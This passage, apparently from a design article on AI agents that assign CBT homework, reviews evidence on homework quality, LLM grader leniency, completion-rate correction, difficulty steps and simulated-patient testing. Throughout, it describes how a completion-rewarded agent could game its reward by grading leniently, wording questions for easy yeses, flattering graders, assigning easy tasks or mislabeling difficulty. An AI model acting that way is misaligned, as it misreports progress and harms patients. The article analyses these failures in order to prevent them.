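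A quality score of 5 means the patient did the right exposure for the right length of time, with few compulsions or safety aids. The step from 4 to 5 therefore roughly separates partial attempts from those that meet a task standard. Patients who rated the quality of their own exposures below 5 had more symptoms of OCD and anxiety at follow-up than those who rated it 5 or higher.

This evidence supports judging quality more strongly than the study of autistic children counts against it, but it also has weaknesses. The ratings covered exposures done with a therapist as well as homework. Resisting compulsions is also part of recovering from OCD, so the third item partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. According to Tjelle and colleagues, this item explained most of the variation in outcome in Wheaton, Galfalvy and colleagues (2016), *Patient adherence and treatment outcome with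 exposure and response prevention for OCD*. Patients who resisted compulsions about 90% of the time did well, while those who resisted them 75% of the time or less had a poor prognosis.

A clinic that assigns many kinds of homework can follow the PEAS by describing each score in terms of what the patient did. For example, "gave in to compulsions afterwards" is easier to judge consistently than "fairly good".

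### Whether quality predicts more than quantity

The 2016 meta-analysis by Kazantzis and colleagues is the most direct test of whether quality matters more than quantity. It pooled 17 studies with 2,312 patients and reports results as Hedges' g, which expresses an effect in standard deviations.

| Measure of homework | When researchers measured outcome | g | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Patients |
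|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | End of treatment | 0.79 | 0.57 to 1.02 | 15 | 1,537 |
| Quality | End of treatment | 0.78 | 0.03 to 1.53 | 3 | 417 |
| Quantity | Follow-up | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.74 | 7 | 1,291 |
| Quality | Follow-up | 1.07 | 0.06 to 2.08 | 3 | 417 |

At the end of treatment, quality and quantity predicted improvement almost equally well. At follow-up, the estimate for quality was about twice as large, but only three studies measured quality. The difference between the estimates (quality minus quantity) was −0.01 at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval about −0.79 to 0.77) and 0.56 at follow-up (about −0.48 to 1.60). Both intervals include a substantial advantage for either measure. They treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly right because at least one study must have measured both.

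A designer therefore can't justify quality standards by saying that quality predicts improvement better than quantity. If both predict it equally well, a long quality questionnaire may not be worth the patient's time, and a strict count would be enough for many purposes.

A strict count still needs a definition of what to count. In ordinary therapy, patients who do more homework may also do it better, but this link, like the one between completion and improvement, may not hold once an agent is rewarded for the count. The main reason to set a task standard is to keep the meaning of "done" fixed while the agent learns, and a short list of required elements is enough to do this. That reason would apply even if, in ordinary care, measuring homework quality as well as completion did not help predict improvement.

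### Who does the rating

Kazantzis, Deane and Ronan (2004), in *Assessing compliance with homework assignments*, reviewed 32 studies of homework and found that 23 used only one source of information about whether patients did it.

Whether homework predicts outcome can depend on who rates it. Schmidt and Woolaway-Bickel (2000), in *The effects of treatment compliance on outcome in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, followed 48 patients with panic disorder through 12 sessions. Therapists' ratings of the homework predicted improvement on most outcomes, but patients' estimates were unrelated to most of them. Therapists' and independent raters' judgments of the work's quality predicted outcome better than their judgments of its quantity.

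Therapists may give higher ratings to patients who are visibly improving, which would inflate this link. The study used independent raters, so this bias is less likely to explain the advantage of quality, although the study was small.

Patients were better raters in the OCD study. Their ratings correlated with symptoms at the three-month follow-up about as strongly as the therapists' did (−.45 and −.42), and the combined rating correlated more strongly than either. Patients were also stricter, rating their adherence at 5.66 on average, compared with the therapists' 6.23. They had just spent whole days practising with a therapist and used a scale with concrete descriptions, so they may have known better than most patients what a good exposure looks like. Designers shouldn't expect the same accuracy from app users who have only a tick box.

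The 2016 meta-analysis also compared patient ratings, therapist ratings and objective measures, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and Kazantzis and colleagues call the differences tentative. The evidence doesn't show that any one source is best, but it supports collecting the patient's account and having someone else judge at least some of the same homework.

### Why the agent should not grade homework

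An agent that both assigns and grades homework can raise its reward by grading more leniently, without any effect on the patient. Suppose the bandit from the dog example could also choose how strictly to grade. If it accepted every reply, all five levels would earn one point per assignment. The reward would contain no information about the tasks, and the clinic would see a 100% completion rate whatever the agent assigned.

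The agent could also get this effect without changing the standard. A patient who spent two minutes near a dog can truthfully answer yes to "Did you manage some time near a dog?" but not to "Did you stay for thirty minutes?" An agent that words its own check-in questions can learn to favour the first kind because it brings more reward. The agent could also write a flattering summary for whoever grades the homework.

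The grader should be a person or program separate from the agent and not trained on the completion reward. It should receive the standard set before the attempt, questions written by a clinician, and the patient's own answers. The agent should not be able to edit the standard, the questions, or the answers. The grader should not see the agent's summary or its prediction of whether the patient would finish.

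Another reason for the separation is that developers usually want a CBT agent to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a bad quality in a grader, especially when the person hoping to pass is anxious or depressed.

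Using a separate grader removes the agent's direct control over the grade, but the agent can still learn which submissions a lenient grader will accept. If the grader is also a language model, it may share the agent's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

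### How lenient language-model graders are

Language models that grade open-ended work often accept too much. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models for comparison. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

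Overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. A team choosing a homework grader should check what share of inadequate submissions it accepts rather than how often it agrees with clinicians overall.

Using several judges helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

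Newer models have the same tendency in a task closer to checking homework. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on judging whether AI agents had finished tasks on computers and phones, using 1,019 records of the agents' work. The models were much more likely to accept a failed attempt that the agent described as a success than to reject a real success. On the 284 hardest cases, the best model was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%, close to chance.

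Sun and colleagues found that the judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. This is a good reason to keep the CBT agent's summary from the grader, although a homework grader usually has no screenshots and must rely on the patient's report. The judges were also told to fail any answer the agent had not obtained or checked through the computer, even if it was correct. They were still lenient, so a written standard alone may not make a model strict.

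Some model graders are instead too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grading of answers to legal questions with human grading. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so its grades would have put the share of correct answers at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% under human grading. It tended to reject correct answers that lacked detail. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also cites research in which models gave essays lower scores than people did.

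The legal grader could compare each answer with an official one. In the study of warm models, a grader given both the correct and the incorrect answer agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of responses. A detailed task standard might similarly help a homework grader, but none of these studies tested grading of CBT homework. A clinic has to measure its own grader's errors, and measure them again when it changes the model.

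### Correcting the completion rate

In an invented example, a clinic receives 1,000 homework submissions. Some fully meet the task standard, some are partial attempts, and some are empty, meaning they contain no real attempt.

| Submission | Number | Share the grader accepts | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 | 98% | 490 |
| Partial | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Empty | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68% | 680 |

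The recorded completion rate is 68%, but the true rate is 50%, and nearly all of the error comes from partial attempts. This grader is stricter than most in the programming study. A grader that accepted 96% of full submissions and 75% of the rest would have recorded about 86%.

The clinic doesn't know the true rate, so it draws a random sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions. Clinicians grade them by the same standard without seeing the grader's decisions. On average, they will find that about 72 of the accepted submissions and 3 of the rejected ones are full. The clinic then weights these shares by how common each decision was:

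true rate ≈ (0.68 × 0.72) + (0.32 × 0.03) ≈ 0.50

With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted submissions, so grading 150 of those and 50 of the rejected ones would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

Clinicians will sometimes disagree, and the correction can be no more accurate than their grades. Sun and colleagues had three people label each record independently and sent split decisions to two senior reviewers, who discussed the case until they reached a verdict. For a smaller sample, a clinic could have two clinicians grade independently and discuss any disagreements.

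Jain and colleagues use a different correction, based on how often a judge accepts valid and invalid work. Rearranged for this example, their equation is:

true rate = (recorded rate − false acceptance rate) / (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The grader accepts 98% of full submissions and wrongly accepts 190 of the other 500, or 38%, so it accepts 68% overall. The corrected rate is (0.68 − 0.38) / (0.98 − 0.38) = 0.50, which again matches the true rate. With human labels for five models' feedback, a fuller version of this method estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, while the worst single judge was off by 17.6.

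With this correction, a team can measure the two acceptance rates once and reuse them, but reusing them is risky while the agent is still learning. Suppose the agent changes its assignments, and the next 1,000 submissions include 400 full, 500 partial and 100 empty ones. The grader treats each kind as before and accepts 697. The recorded rate rises from 68% to 69.7%, which the old correction turns into 53%, although the true rate has fallen to 40%.

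The correction fails because the false acceptance rate depends on the mix of partial and empty submissions. The rate was 38% in the first batch and 51% in the second. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that stable rates are a strong assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction of this kind that allows a judge's accuracy to differ between groups of outputs. For a homework agent, the simplest protection is to have clinicians grade a new random sample after every update and at regular intervals in between.

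Correcting the average also leaves the agent's incentive unchanged if the grader's decisions are still its reward. A partial submission is 55 percentage points more likely to be accepted than an empty one, but a full submission is only 38 points more likely to be accepted than a partial one. The agent therefore gains more from getting patients to start than from helping them finish. If the grader accepted only 20% of partial attempts, those differences would be 15 and 78 points. The clinic may be able to reach that rate by having the grader check each required element separately and accept only submissions that contain them all. It can test this on the sample that its clinicians have already graded.

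### Crediting effort without paying the agent for it

A patient who stood near the dog for twelve minutes and then left has done something difficult and deserves to hear so. The agent should get no completion reward for it. Both are possible if the clinic keeps three records of each attempt:

1. The message to the patient acknowledges what they did. "You went, and you stayed for twelve minutes" is encouraging and true. "You completed your homework" is not true, and it could leave the patient thinking that twelve minutes was the goal.
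2. The clinical record describes what happened, including when and why the patient stopped. Albaum and colleagues recommend recording effort, difficulty and how the patient felt about the homework, none of which fits in a tick box.
3. The reward record contains a 1 if the attempt met the standard and a 0 if it did not. Only this record goes into training.

One reason to give the agent half a point for a partial attempt is that harder tasks probably produce more of them, so half points would weaken its incentive to avoid hard homework. In the dog example, however, half points would not remove that incentive. Even if every patient who failed to complete level 4 made a partial attempt, the agent would average 0.75 points there, compared with at least 0.95 at level 1. The agent would also earn points for tasks that patients repeatedly start and abandon.

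Leaving partial attempts out of the calculation is worse. In the first batch of submissions, it would give a completion rate of 500 out of 700, or 71%, which is even higher than the lenient grader's figure. The agent could raise the rate further by turning empty submissions into partial ones, because that would remove them from the total.

The agent gets a reward of 0 for a partial attempt, so the clinic needs a rule for what happens next. The agent should first find out why the patient didn't finish, as it would after a refusal, then offer one of the listed adaptations or refer the case to the clinician. For the patient who left after twelve minutes because the dog barked, the clinician might keep the thirty-minute target and add barking to the written prediction.

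## Raising task difficulty in steps

Once a clinic knows whether a patient met this week's task standard, it has to decide whether next week's homework should be harder. A difficulty floor only keeps the agent from assigning tasks that are too easy, so the clinic also needs graded difficulty, a planned order of tasks from easier to harder with rules for moving between them.

### How therapists grade tasks

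For anxiety, the therapist and patient draw up a fear hierarchy, a list of feared situations ordered by how much distress the patient expects from each. Patients often rate this distress from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the example of a person with social anxiety who puts meeting two or three friends near the bottom and giving a public talk at the top. For fear of contamination, Kemp and colleagues use a list that runs from eating a snack that has touched a tabletop to eating one that has touched the inside of a garbage can.

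Treatments differ in when patients move to harder tasks. In *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the timing of the exposure treatment depends on the session number. Patients begin with items that cause little distress, first in the session and then as homework. They start items rated 6 or 7 out of 10 in session 6 and higher-rated items in session 9.

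Other treatments raise the difficulty only after the patient's anxiety has fallen. In *Virtual reality exposure and response prevention in the treatment of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients rated their anxiety every five minutes and moved on once it had dropped and they could tolerate it well. The protocol for *Collaborative Interventions for Circulation and Depression (COINCIDE)*, a trial with depressed patients who also have diabetes or heart disease, is stricter, requiring patients to repeat each step between sessions until it causes minimal anxiety.

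COINCIDE uses a fear hierarchy because avoidance can lead to withdrawal and depression. But the main obstacle in depression is often effort or lack of interest, so therapists also grade activities by how demanding they are. Someone who has stopped seeing friends might answer a message one week, make a ten-minute call the next, and meet a friend for coffee the week after.

### A steady climb is not always best

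Some researchers think exposure works better when the difficulty of tasks varies instead of rising steadily. Jacoby, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Is the hierarchy necessary?*, randomly assigned 40 adults with distressing unwanted thoughts to four sessions of exposure. One group worked through a hierarchy from easier to harder tasks, while the other did them in a varied order. The groups' results did not differ significantly after treatment or three months later. But the difference at three months was moderate in size, because the varied group had kept improving while the gradual group had only maintained its gains.

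Five of the 19 people in the gradual group withdrew, and none of the 21 in the varied group did. If the risk of withdrawal had been the same in both groups, all five withdrawals would have fallen in the gradual group less than 2% of the time. This would surprise anyone who assumes that raising difficulty gradually keeps people in treatment. But the participants had only moderate obsessions and were not a clinical sample, so patients with severe OCD might react differently.

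*Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of exposure in 1,328 people with OCD. Traditional exposure is meant to make fear fade through repetition, while the inhibitory learning approach is meant to prove fearful predictions wrong. The number of patients who responded to treatment did not differ significantly between the two. The study was a conference poster, and its abstract does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

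The best starting level may also depend on the patient. In *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy*, Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues (2026) studied patients with panic disorder or social anxiety who tested their fearful predictions. When patients were most certain that something bad would happen, those with more negative emotions changed their expectations less after the exposure. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such patients might start with outcomes they consider about 50% likely and leave more extreme ones for later, but have not tested this.

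Patients may prefer a gradual increase in difficulty even if it doesn't improve their results. In *The treatment experiences of women with perinatal OCD*, women in psychiatric mother and baby units said they wanted to face their worst fears gradually and to control what they did and when. At first, one woman was only present while staff bathed her baby. She then helped, and finally bathed him herself with a staff member present.

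A designer therefore doesn't have to make every week harder than the last. But the plan must include hard tasks, because an agent rewarded for completion could keep assigning easy weeks and justify them as variety. One solution is to require that difficulty average at least level 3 over any four weeks, and to have a clinician set the order of the levels or a program draw it at random.

### Why the agent should not control the step

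Patients complete harder tasks less often, so an agent rewarded for completion has no reason to assign them. Telling the agent to raise difficulty "when the patient is ready" doesn't help if the agent also judges readiness. If the reward for hard tasks is too large, the agent instead benefits from declaring patients ready too soon.

The clinician should write the step rule, and the separate grader should supply its inputs. The agent can still choose among approved exercises at the current level, explain them, and send reminders. It can also suggest an exception to the clinician, as long as its reward plays no part in the decision.

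Even a rule that the agent can't change may reward it for the wrong thing, as a walking programme shows. Heapy, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative pain education and self-management (COPES)*, describe a planned trial of CBT for 230 patients with chronic low back pain. One group sees a therapist, while the other receives treatment through automated phone calls and recorded messages from a therapist. Patients in both groups carry a pedometer, and from week 3 they get a new walking goal every week:

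goal = 1.10 × last week's average daily steps

A patient who averaged 3,000 steps a day in week 2 gets a goal of 3,300. If they then average only 2,500, the next goal is 2,750. They would complete their homework by reaching that goal, even though they'd be walking 250 fewer steps a day than in week 2.

Each goal is 10% more than the patient walked the week before, so the goal falls whenever the patient walks less than about 91% of it (1 / 1.10). A patient who meets every goal exactly would go from 3,000 steps to about 6,430 in week 10. One who always walks 90% of the goal would be at about 2,770.

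For a person with back pain, a lower goal after a bad week can be sensible. COPES has no learning agent, so no program gets more reward when the goal falls. But if an agent earned a point for every goal met, a bad week would make its next points easier to earn, and the reward would give it little incentive to help the patient return to their earlier step count. The table compares three ways to set the goal after the week at 2,500 steps.

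| Rule | Next goal | Compared with last week | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPES formula | 2,750 | +10% | −8% |
| Fixed schedule, rising 10% a week | 3,630 | +45% | +21% |
| COPES formula with a floor of 3,000 | 3,000 | +20% | No change |

Under a fixed schedule, a bad week doesn't make later homework easier, but the schedule can soon become unrealistic. *Adaptive Cognitive Training with Reinforcement Learning* (Zini, Le Piane and Gaspari, 2022) cites a study of CalFit, an app that set personal step goals for students. Over ten weeks, daily steps rose among these students and fell among those with a constant goal of 10,000. The study did not test a schedule of rising goals, but it does support fitting goals to the person.

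The formula with a floor seems best of the three for most patients. It still adapts, but a clinician has to approve any goal below the starting point. The floor should also rise as the patient improves, or the goal for someone who had reached 6,000 steps could drop back to 3,000 without review.

COPES can't show which rule works best, because both groups use the same formula.

### An eight-week example

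CBT homework often has levels instead of step counts, so the rule must define when to change level. Suppose the patient who fears dogs starts at level 2, moves up after two completions in a row, and moves down after two misses in a row. This example uses the invented benefits from the five-level table.

| Week | Level | Result | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Completed | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Completed | 1 |
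| 3 | 3 | Completed | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | Completed | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | Missed | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | Missed | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | Completed | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | Completed | 2 |

As the difficulty rises, the patient completes six of the eight homework tasks and gains 10 points. If they stayed at level 1 and completed all eight, they would gain only 1.6 points. An agent rewarded for each completed task would receive a reward of 6 for raising the difficulty and 8 for keeping the patient at level 1.

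The two misses may mean that going from ten metres to two is too big a step. The clinician could add a task at five metres before the patient tries level 4 again in week 9.

The rule also depends on honest grading. If the grader had accepted partial attempts in weeks 5 and 6, the patient would have moved up to level 5 without completing level 4.

Eight weeks of one patient's results could be luck, but we can calculate the rule's long-run results if the chances of completion stayed the same. This patient would spend about 45% of weeks at level 4 and most of the rest at levels 3 and 5. The average benefit would be 1.32 points a week, or 88% of the best possible. The second, more fearful patient would spend most weeks at levels 2 and 3 and get 87% of the best possible. Nobody has to estimate either patient's chances of completion to use the rule.

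Both patients would complete only about half their homework, which could look like failure to a manager who sees only the completion rate. If misses are likely to make patients quit, the clinic can use a more cautious rule, such as moving down a step after a single miss. This would raise the first patient's completion rate to 70% but lower the average benefit to 1.14 points.

### Algorithms that set difficulty

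Software for education and cognitive training already adjusts difficulty automatically. Zini and colleagues built an agent for exercises that train attention and memory. In one exercise, students click on a target image as pictures slide across the screen. The agent can change one setting at a time, such as the speed or the number of distractions, or change nothing.

The agent's reward is the student's performance, a score from 0 to 1 that counts wrong clicks and missed targets equally. With 15 correct clicks, 4 wrong ones and 5 missed targets, the score is 0.77. After each exercise, the agent updates its estimate of how much reward a given change of setting will bring in the long run:

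new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + λ × estimate for the next change − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and λ makes later rewards count for less.

The reward has no term for difficulty, so a perfect score on the easiest exercise earns the maximum. Even so, the agent almost never lowered the difficulty. Zini and colleagues attribute this to the students, who were healthy and rarely failed. Harder exercises therefore reduced the agent's reward very little. Each training session also followed a plan that ran from the lowest level to the highest. The paper doesn't examine whether these conditions prevented the agent from settling on easy exercises, but they are the most likely explanation. They would not stop a CBT agent from settling on easy homework if its patients completed far less homework as it got harder.

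Ten students trained with the learned policy, and ten others trained with a rule written by experts, which raised the difficulty after two consecutive scores above 80%. On a separate test with a maximum of 60 points, the learned-policy group improved by 7.7 points and the expert-rule group by 2.8. The learned-policy group also needed fewer attention exercises, 11.9 per student compared with 22.2. A week later, the groups did about equally well on the hardest exercises. The study suggests that requiring two successes at every level can waste time for people who find the tasks easy, but it does not show that performance is a safe reward for patients who often fail.

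Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reward learning progress instead. One of their two algorithms, ZPDES, compares a student's recent attempts at an activity with earlier ones:

reward = success rate in the latest half of attempts − success rate in the half before

If a child solves one of the first four exercises and three of the next four, the reward is .75 − .25 = .50. An activity that the child always solves earns 0, and so does one that the child never solves. The bandit then updates the activity's weight:

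new weight = β × old weight + η × reward

The numbers β and η control how much past and new rewards count. The bandit mostly picks activities in proportion to their weights, but sometimes picks at random. A teacher sets the order of difficulty. A harder activity becomes available when the child's success rate passes a threshold and the easier activity's weight has fallen far enough below the harder one's.

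Their other algorithm, RiARiT, estimates the child's skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares it with the skill a task requires:

reward = required skill − estimated skill

new estimate = old estimate + α × reward

The reward is 0 unless the child succeeds at a task above the estimate or fails one below it, so success at an easy task earns nothing.

Clement and colleagues tested both algorithms, ZPDES and RiARiT, with 400 schoolchildren aged 7 and 8 who practised paying and giving change. Some children followed a sequence designed by an expert, and a control group did not use the software. In the most advanced type of exercise, children reached an average level of 1.05 with ZPDES, 0.70 with RiARiT and 0.14 with the expert's sequence. In the most basic type, children got further with the expert's sequence (5.42, compared with 2.79 for ZPDES). The algorithms moved children on to new types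 of exercise sooner. Because the software chose the exercises, these levels partly reflect what it offered rather than what children learned.

CBT produces far less data than tutoring. A child can solve dozens of exercises in one lesson, but eight weekly assignments would give a CBT agent only one progress score. The agent could also exploit this score when an exercise is new. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024), which builds on ZPDES, treats missing earlier attempts as failures. If a CBT agent did the same and compared the last two attempts with the two before, a patient who looked at a new photo of a dog twice would appear to have improved from 0% to 100%, and the agent would earn the maximum reward. An agent that can write its own exercises could repeat this with a new photo every two weeks. To prevent this, the clinic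 should count all such photos as one exercise and measure what the patient can already do before the exercise starts.

Another option is to reward difficulty directly. Girard, Vie and colleagues, in *Optimizing Human Learning using Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent the difficulty of a question if the student answers correctly and nothing otherwise. The agent also keeps an estimate of the student's ability:

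new ability = old ability + K × (result − predicted chance of success)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K scales the change. A correct answer with a predicted probability of 95% raises the estimate by only 0.05K, while one with a predicted probability of 27% raises it by 0.73K. Easy successes therefore barely change the agent's estimate of the student. In early tests on existing records, the learned policies earned a higher average reward than the teaching strategies that produced those records, but the researchers had not yet tried them with students.

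This reward is the "completion × level" formula described earlier, so it also depends on how the levels are numbered. Difficulty can be negative in the researchers' model, so they add a constant to make every value positive. For a student of average ability, adding 3 makes the agent prefer questions the student answers correctly about 61% of the time. Adding 10 raises this to 88%.

### How a step rule can go wrong

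The difficulty labels in a hierarchy may be wrong from the start because they depend on how much fear patients expect. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (Hilleke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studied 268 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of situations that seem hard to escape. Before their first exposure, a bus ride, patients expected their fear to peak at 7.7 out of 10 on average, but afterwards they reported a peak of 5.8. In all, 47.4% overestimated their fear by more than a point, and 6.3% underestimated it by more than a point. Their predictions did not become significantly more accurate with practice.

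A patient recorded at level 4 may therefore be doing level 3 work. Clinicians can correct the difficulty labels if the app also records peak fear after the first attempt at each task. Later attempts are less useful because fear usually falls with practice. The agent should not set the labels itself, since it could label an easy task as hard.

An agent can also move a task up a level without making it harder. For example, it could ask the patient to stand two metres from a dog instead of ten, but add that the dog is asleep behind a fence. To prevent this, each level needs its own task standard. The clinic can pool results across patients and check whether fear rises and completion falls from one level to the next. If neither changes, the higher levels are probably no harder. *Adapting CBT for youth anxiety* describes better ways to make exposure more demanding, such as removing whatever makes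 the patient feel safe or combining feared things that the patient has already faced separately.

Under the rule in the eight-week example, a patient who alternates between completing and missing homework never changes level. If patients have a 50% chance of completing each week's homework, one in eight would still be at the same level after four weeks. A simple remedy is to refer patients to a clinician once they have spent four weeks at one level.

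More repetition does not necessarily mean progress. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* found three studies of the amount of exposure, none of which linked more exposure time to better outcomes. Spending too long on preparation may be worse. Dunning and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ratings of severity rose by 0.066 points per session while young patients learned cognitive skills, then fell by 0.11 points per session once exposure began.

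The most serious failure is raising the difficulty for someone who is getting worse. A patient can complete every task while sleeping less, drinking more or becoming suicidal, and a rule that counts only completions would keep making the tasks harder. COPES excluded people with severe depression, suicidality or chest pain after walking a block, so its 10% increase was not designed for them. In an app open to everyone, the agent should stop raising the difficulty and alert a clinician the same day if symptoms worsen markedly or the patient reports a new danger. Switching to easier homework is not enough, because the completion rate could recover while the patient kept getting worse.

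## Testing the agent with simulated patients

A team can look for most of these failures before any patient uses the agent by having the agent assign homework to simulated patients (programs that play the patient) and comparing the homework each one gets. The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from several research projects.

### A test with matched patients

The team starts with 50 patient profiles. Each describes what the patient fears, what they have tried so far and how likely they are to complete each level of homework. The team makes three versions of each profile that differ only in how reluctant the patient is. In one the patient accepts suggestions readily, in another they hesitate, and in the third they object to almost everything. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues similarly combined 50 profiles with three attitudes to generate their ODRA sessions.

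All three copies are equally able to do the homework, so they should get roughly the same tasks. If the objecting copy regularly gets a photo of a dog while the willing copy gets a real dog, the agent is responding to the objections rather than to what the patient can do. The team also needs some patients who really can't manage the task, such as one who has missed it twice because of panic attacks. The agent should simplify the task for them. Without these patients, an agent that never simplified anything would get a perfect result.

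Each simulated treatment lasts eight weeks, because an agent may assign suitable homework at first and make it easier later. For every assignment, the team records the difficulty level, the length and whether the task contains every element its task standard requires. Clinicians check for these elements without knowing which patient received the task or which version of the agent assigned it.

The team then repeats the test with an otherwise identical version of the agent that never received the completion reward. If completion was the only reward, this is the agent before training. If the team used completion rates only to choose between versions, it can compare the version it chose with those it rejected. The table shows invented results for the most willing and the most reluctant copies.

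| Measure | Willing, no reward | Reluctant, no reward | Willing, with reward | Reluctant, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Average minutes | 28 | 25 | 26 | 9 |
| Tasks with all required elements | 97% | 96% | 95% | 61% |
| Recorded completion | 60% | 52% | 66% | 84% |

Without the reward, reluctant patients get homework that is 0.3 levels easier than willing patients get. With the reward, the gap is 1.3 levels, so the reward adds one level. If this added gap varies between profiles with a standard deviation of 1.4 levels, 50 profiles are enough to measure it to within about 0.4 levels. The team should also compare the homework willing patients get with and without the reward, because an agent that gave everyone homework as easy as taking a photo would show no gap.

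The grader needs its own test, for which clinicians write descriptions of 100 full, 100 partial and 100 empty homework attempts. The partial attempts should be ones a lenient grader might accept, such as leaving after twelve minutes or happening to pass a dog on the way to work. The team submits each description directly to the grader, then has a simulated patient report the same attempt through the agent's check-in. If the grader accepts more partial attempts the second time, the agent's questions are making the grading more lenient.

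### How a simulated patient resists

In ODRA, a number from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (highly resistant) controls how the simulated patient behaves. The program updates it after each reply from the therapist:

r(t+1) = r(t) + shift − 0.15 × (r(t) − baseline)

Here r(t) is the patient's resistance at turn t. The language model that plays the patient sets the shift based on how helpful it rates the therapist's last reply. The program keeps the shift between −0.10 and +0.15, so a bad reply can raise resistance more than a good one can lower it. The last term moves resistance 15% of the way back to the patient's baseline each turn.

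A highly resistant patient starts with a resistance of 0.83, which is also their baseline. After a very helpful reply, resistance falls to 0.83 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.73. After a second such reply, it falls to 0.73 − 0.10 − 0.15 × (0.73 − 0.83) = 0.645. Because this is below 0.66, the program replaces its instructions for a negative patient with those for a neutral one. The instructions include example replies and a list of behaviours to avoid.

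Such detailed control is necessary because language models tend to play patients who agree too easily. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues had another model rate how well patients' replies matched their assigned attitude, on a scale from 0 to 2. Three earlier systems scored between 0.70 and 1.19. ODRA scored 1.96, but only 1.18 with the resistance mechanism switched off. In the matched test, a supposedly reluctant patient who accepted everything would behave just like the willing copy, so the agent would pass without facing an objection.

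Compliant patients also make a therapist model look better than it is. ODRA's therapist scored 5.36 out of 6 for strategy with the resistance mechanism off, but 4.09 with it on.

Because ODRA simulates only one session, a homework test also needs a model of whether the patient does the exercise.

### Patients who give up too soon

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, model a person doing a "frictionful" task, which takes long effort with little immediate gratification, as physiotherapy does. They represent the person's progress as a row of steps leading to a goal. Doing the exercise is a burden but may move them one step forward. Skipping it may move them back or lead them to drop out.

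The person also discounts future rewards. If every completed exercise moves them forward, the value of continuing is:

value = goal × γᵏ − burden × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

Here k is the number of steps left, and γ is the patient's discount factor, which is lower for more short-sighted patients. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points, each exercise costs 1 point and four steps remain. For a patient with a γ of 0.9, continuing is worth 6.56 − 3.44 = 3.12 points. For a short-sighted patient with a γ of 0.5, it is worth 0.63 − 1.88 = −1.25 points. If giving up is worth 0 points, the short-sighted patient stops, although both patients value the goal equally and find the exercise equally unpleasant. With only two steps left, the same patient would continue, because continuing would be worth 1 point.

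The AI agent in this work can make the exercise feel less burdensome, for example by giving the person a badge, or make the person temporarily less short-sighted by having them imagine the future vividly. It earns a reward when the person reaches the goal, but not when they complete an exercise. It loses points when they drop out and each time it intervenes.

The best plan depends on the person. In one example, the agent should wait until the last step before the goal to help a very short-sighted person with a heavy burden. If the burden is light, it should help from the start and stop at that last step.

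To test a homework agent, the team has to add an option to assign an easier task. Suppose the agent replaces the exercise with looking at a photo, which carries a penalty of only 0.1 points, and the short-sighted patient believes it helps just as much. With four steps left, continuing now seems worth 0.63 − 0.19 = 0.44 points to the patient, who therefore looks at a photo every week and never moves forward. The agent would receive a completion reward each time but nothing under Nofshin and colleagues' reward.

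To simulate this, the team has to change the model's assumption that people know their real chances of progress. A patient who knew them would skip the photo because it doesn't lead to progress. Nofshin and colleagues, who made that assumption, tested their method on more complex simulated people, but not on patients.

### When a reward teaches the wrong treatment

Rewarding progress instead of completion can still go badly wrong, as a master's thesis from the University of Vienna shows. Tomasiak (2024), in *Optimizing Exposure Therapy Protocols Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to treat simulated patients who had learned to fear one cue, such as a picture or a sound, but not another. The patients followed a standard model of learning:

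new fear = old fear + learning rate × (what happened − what the patient expected)

The agent chose 24 presentations of the cues, separately or together, with or without an unpleasant event. A test of the patient's fear then determined the reward. In this model, the fastest treatment is to present the feared cue 24 times without the unpleasant event. Tomasiak tried six rewards, training 20 agents with each.

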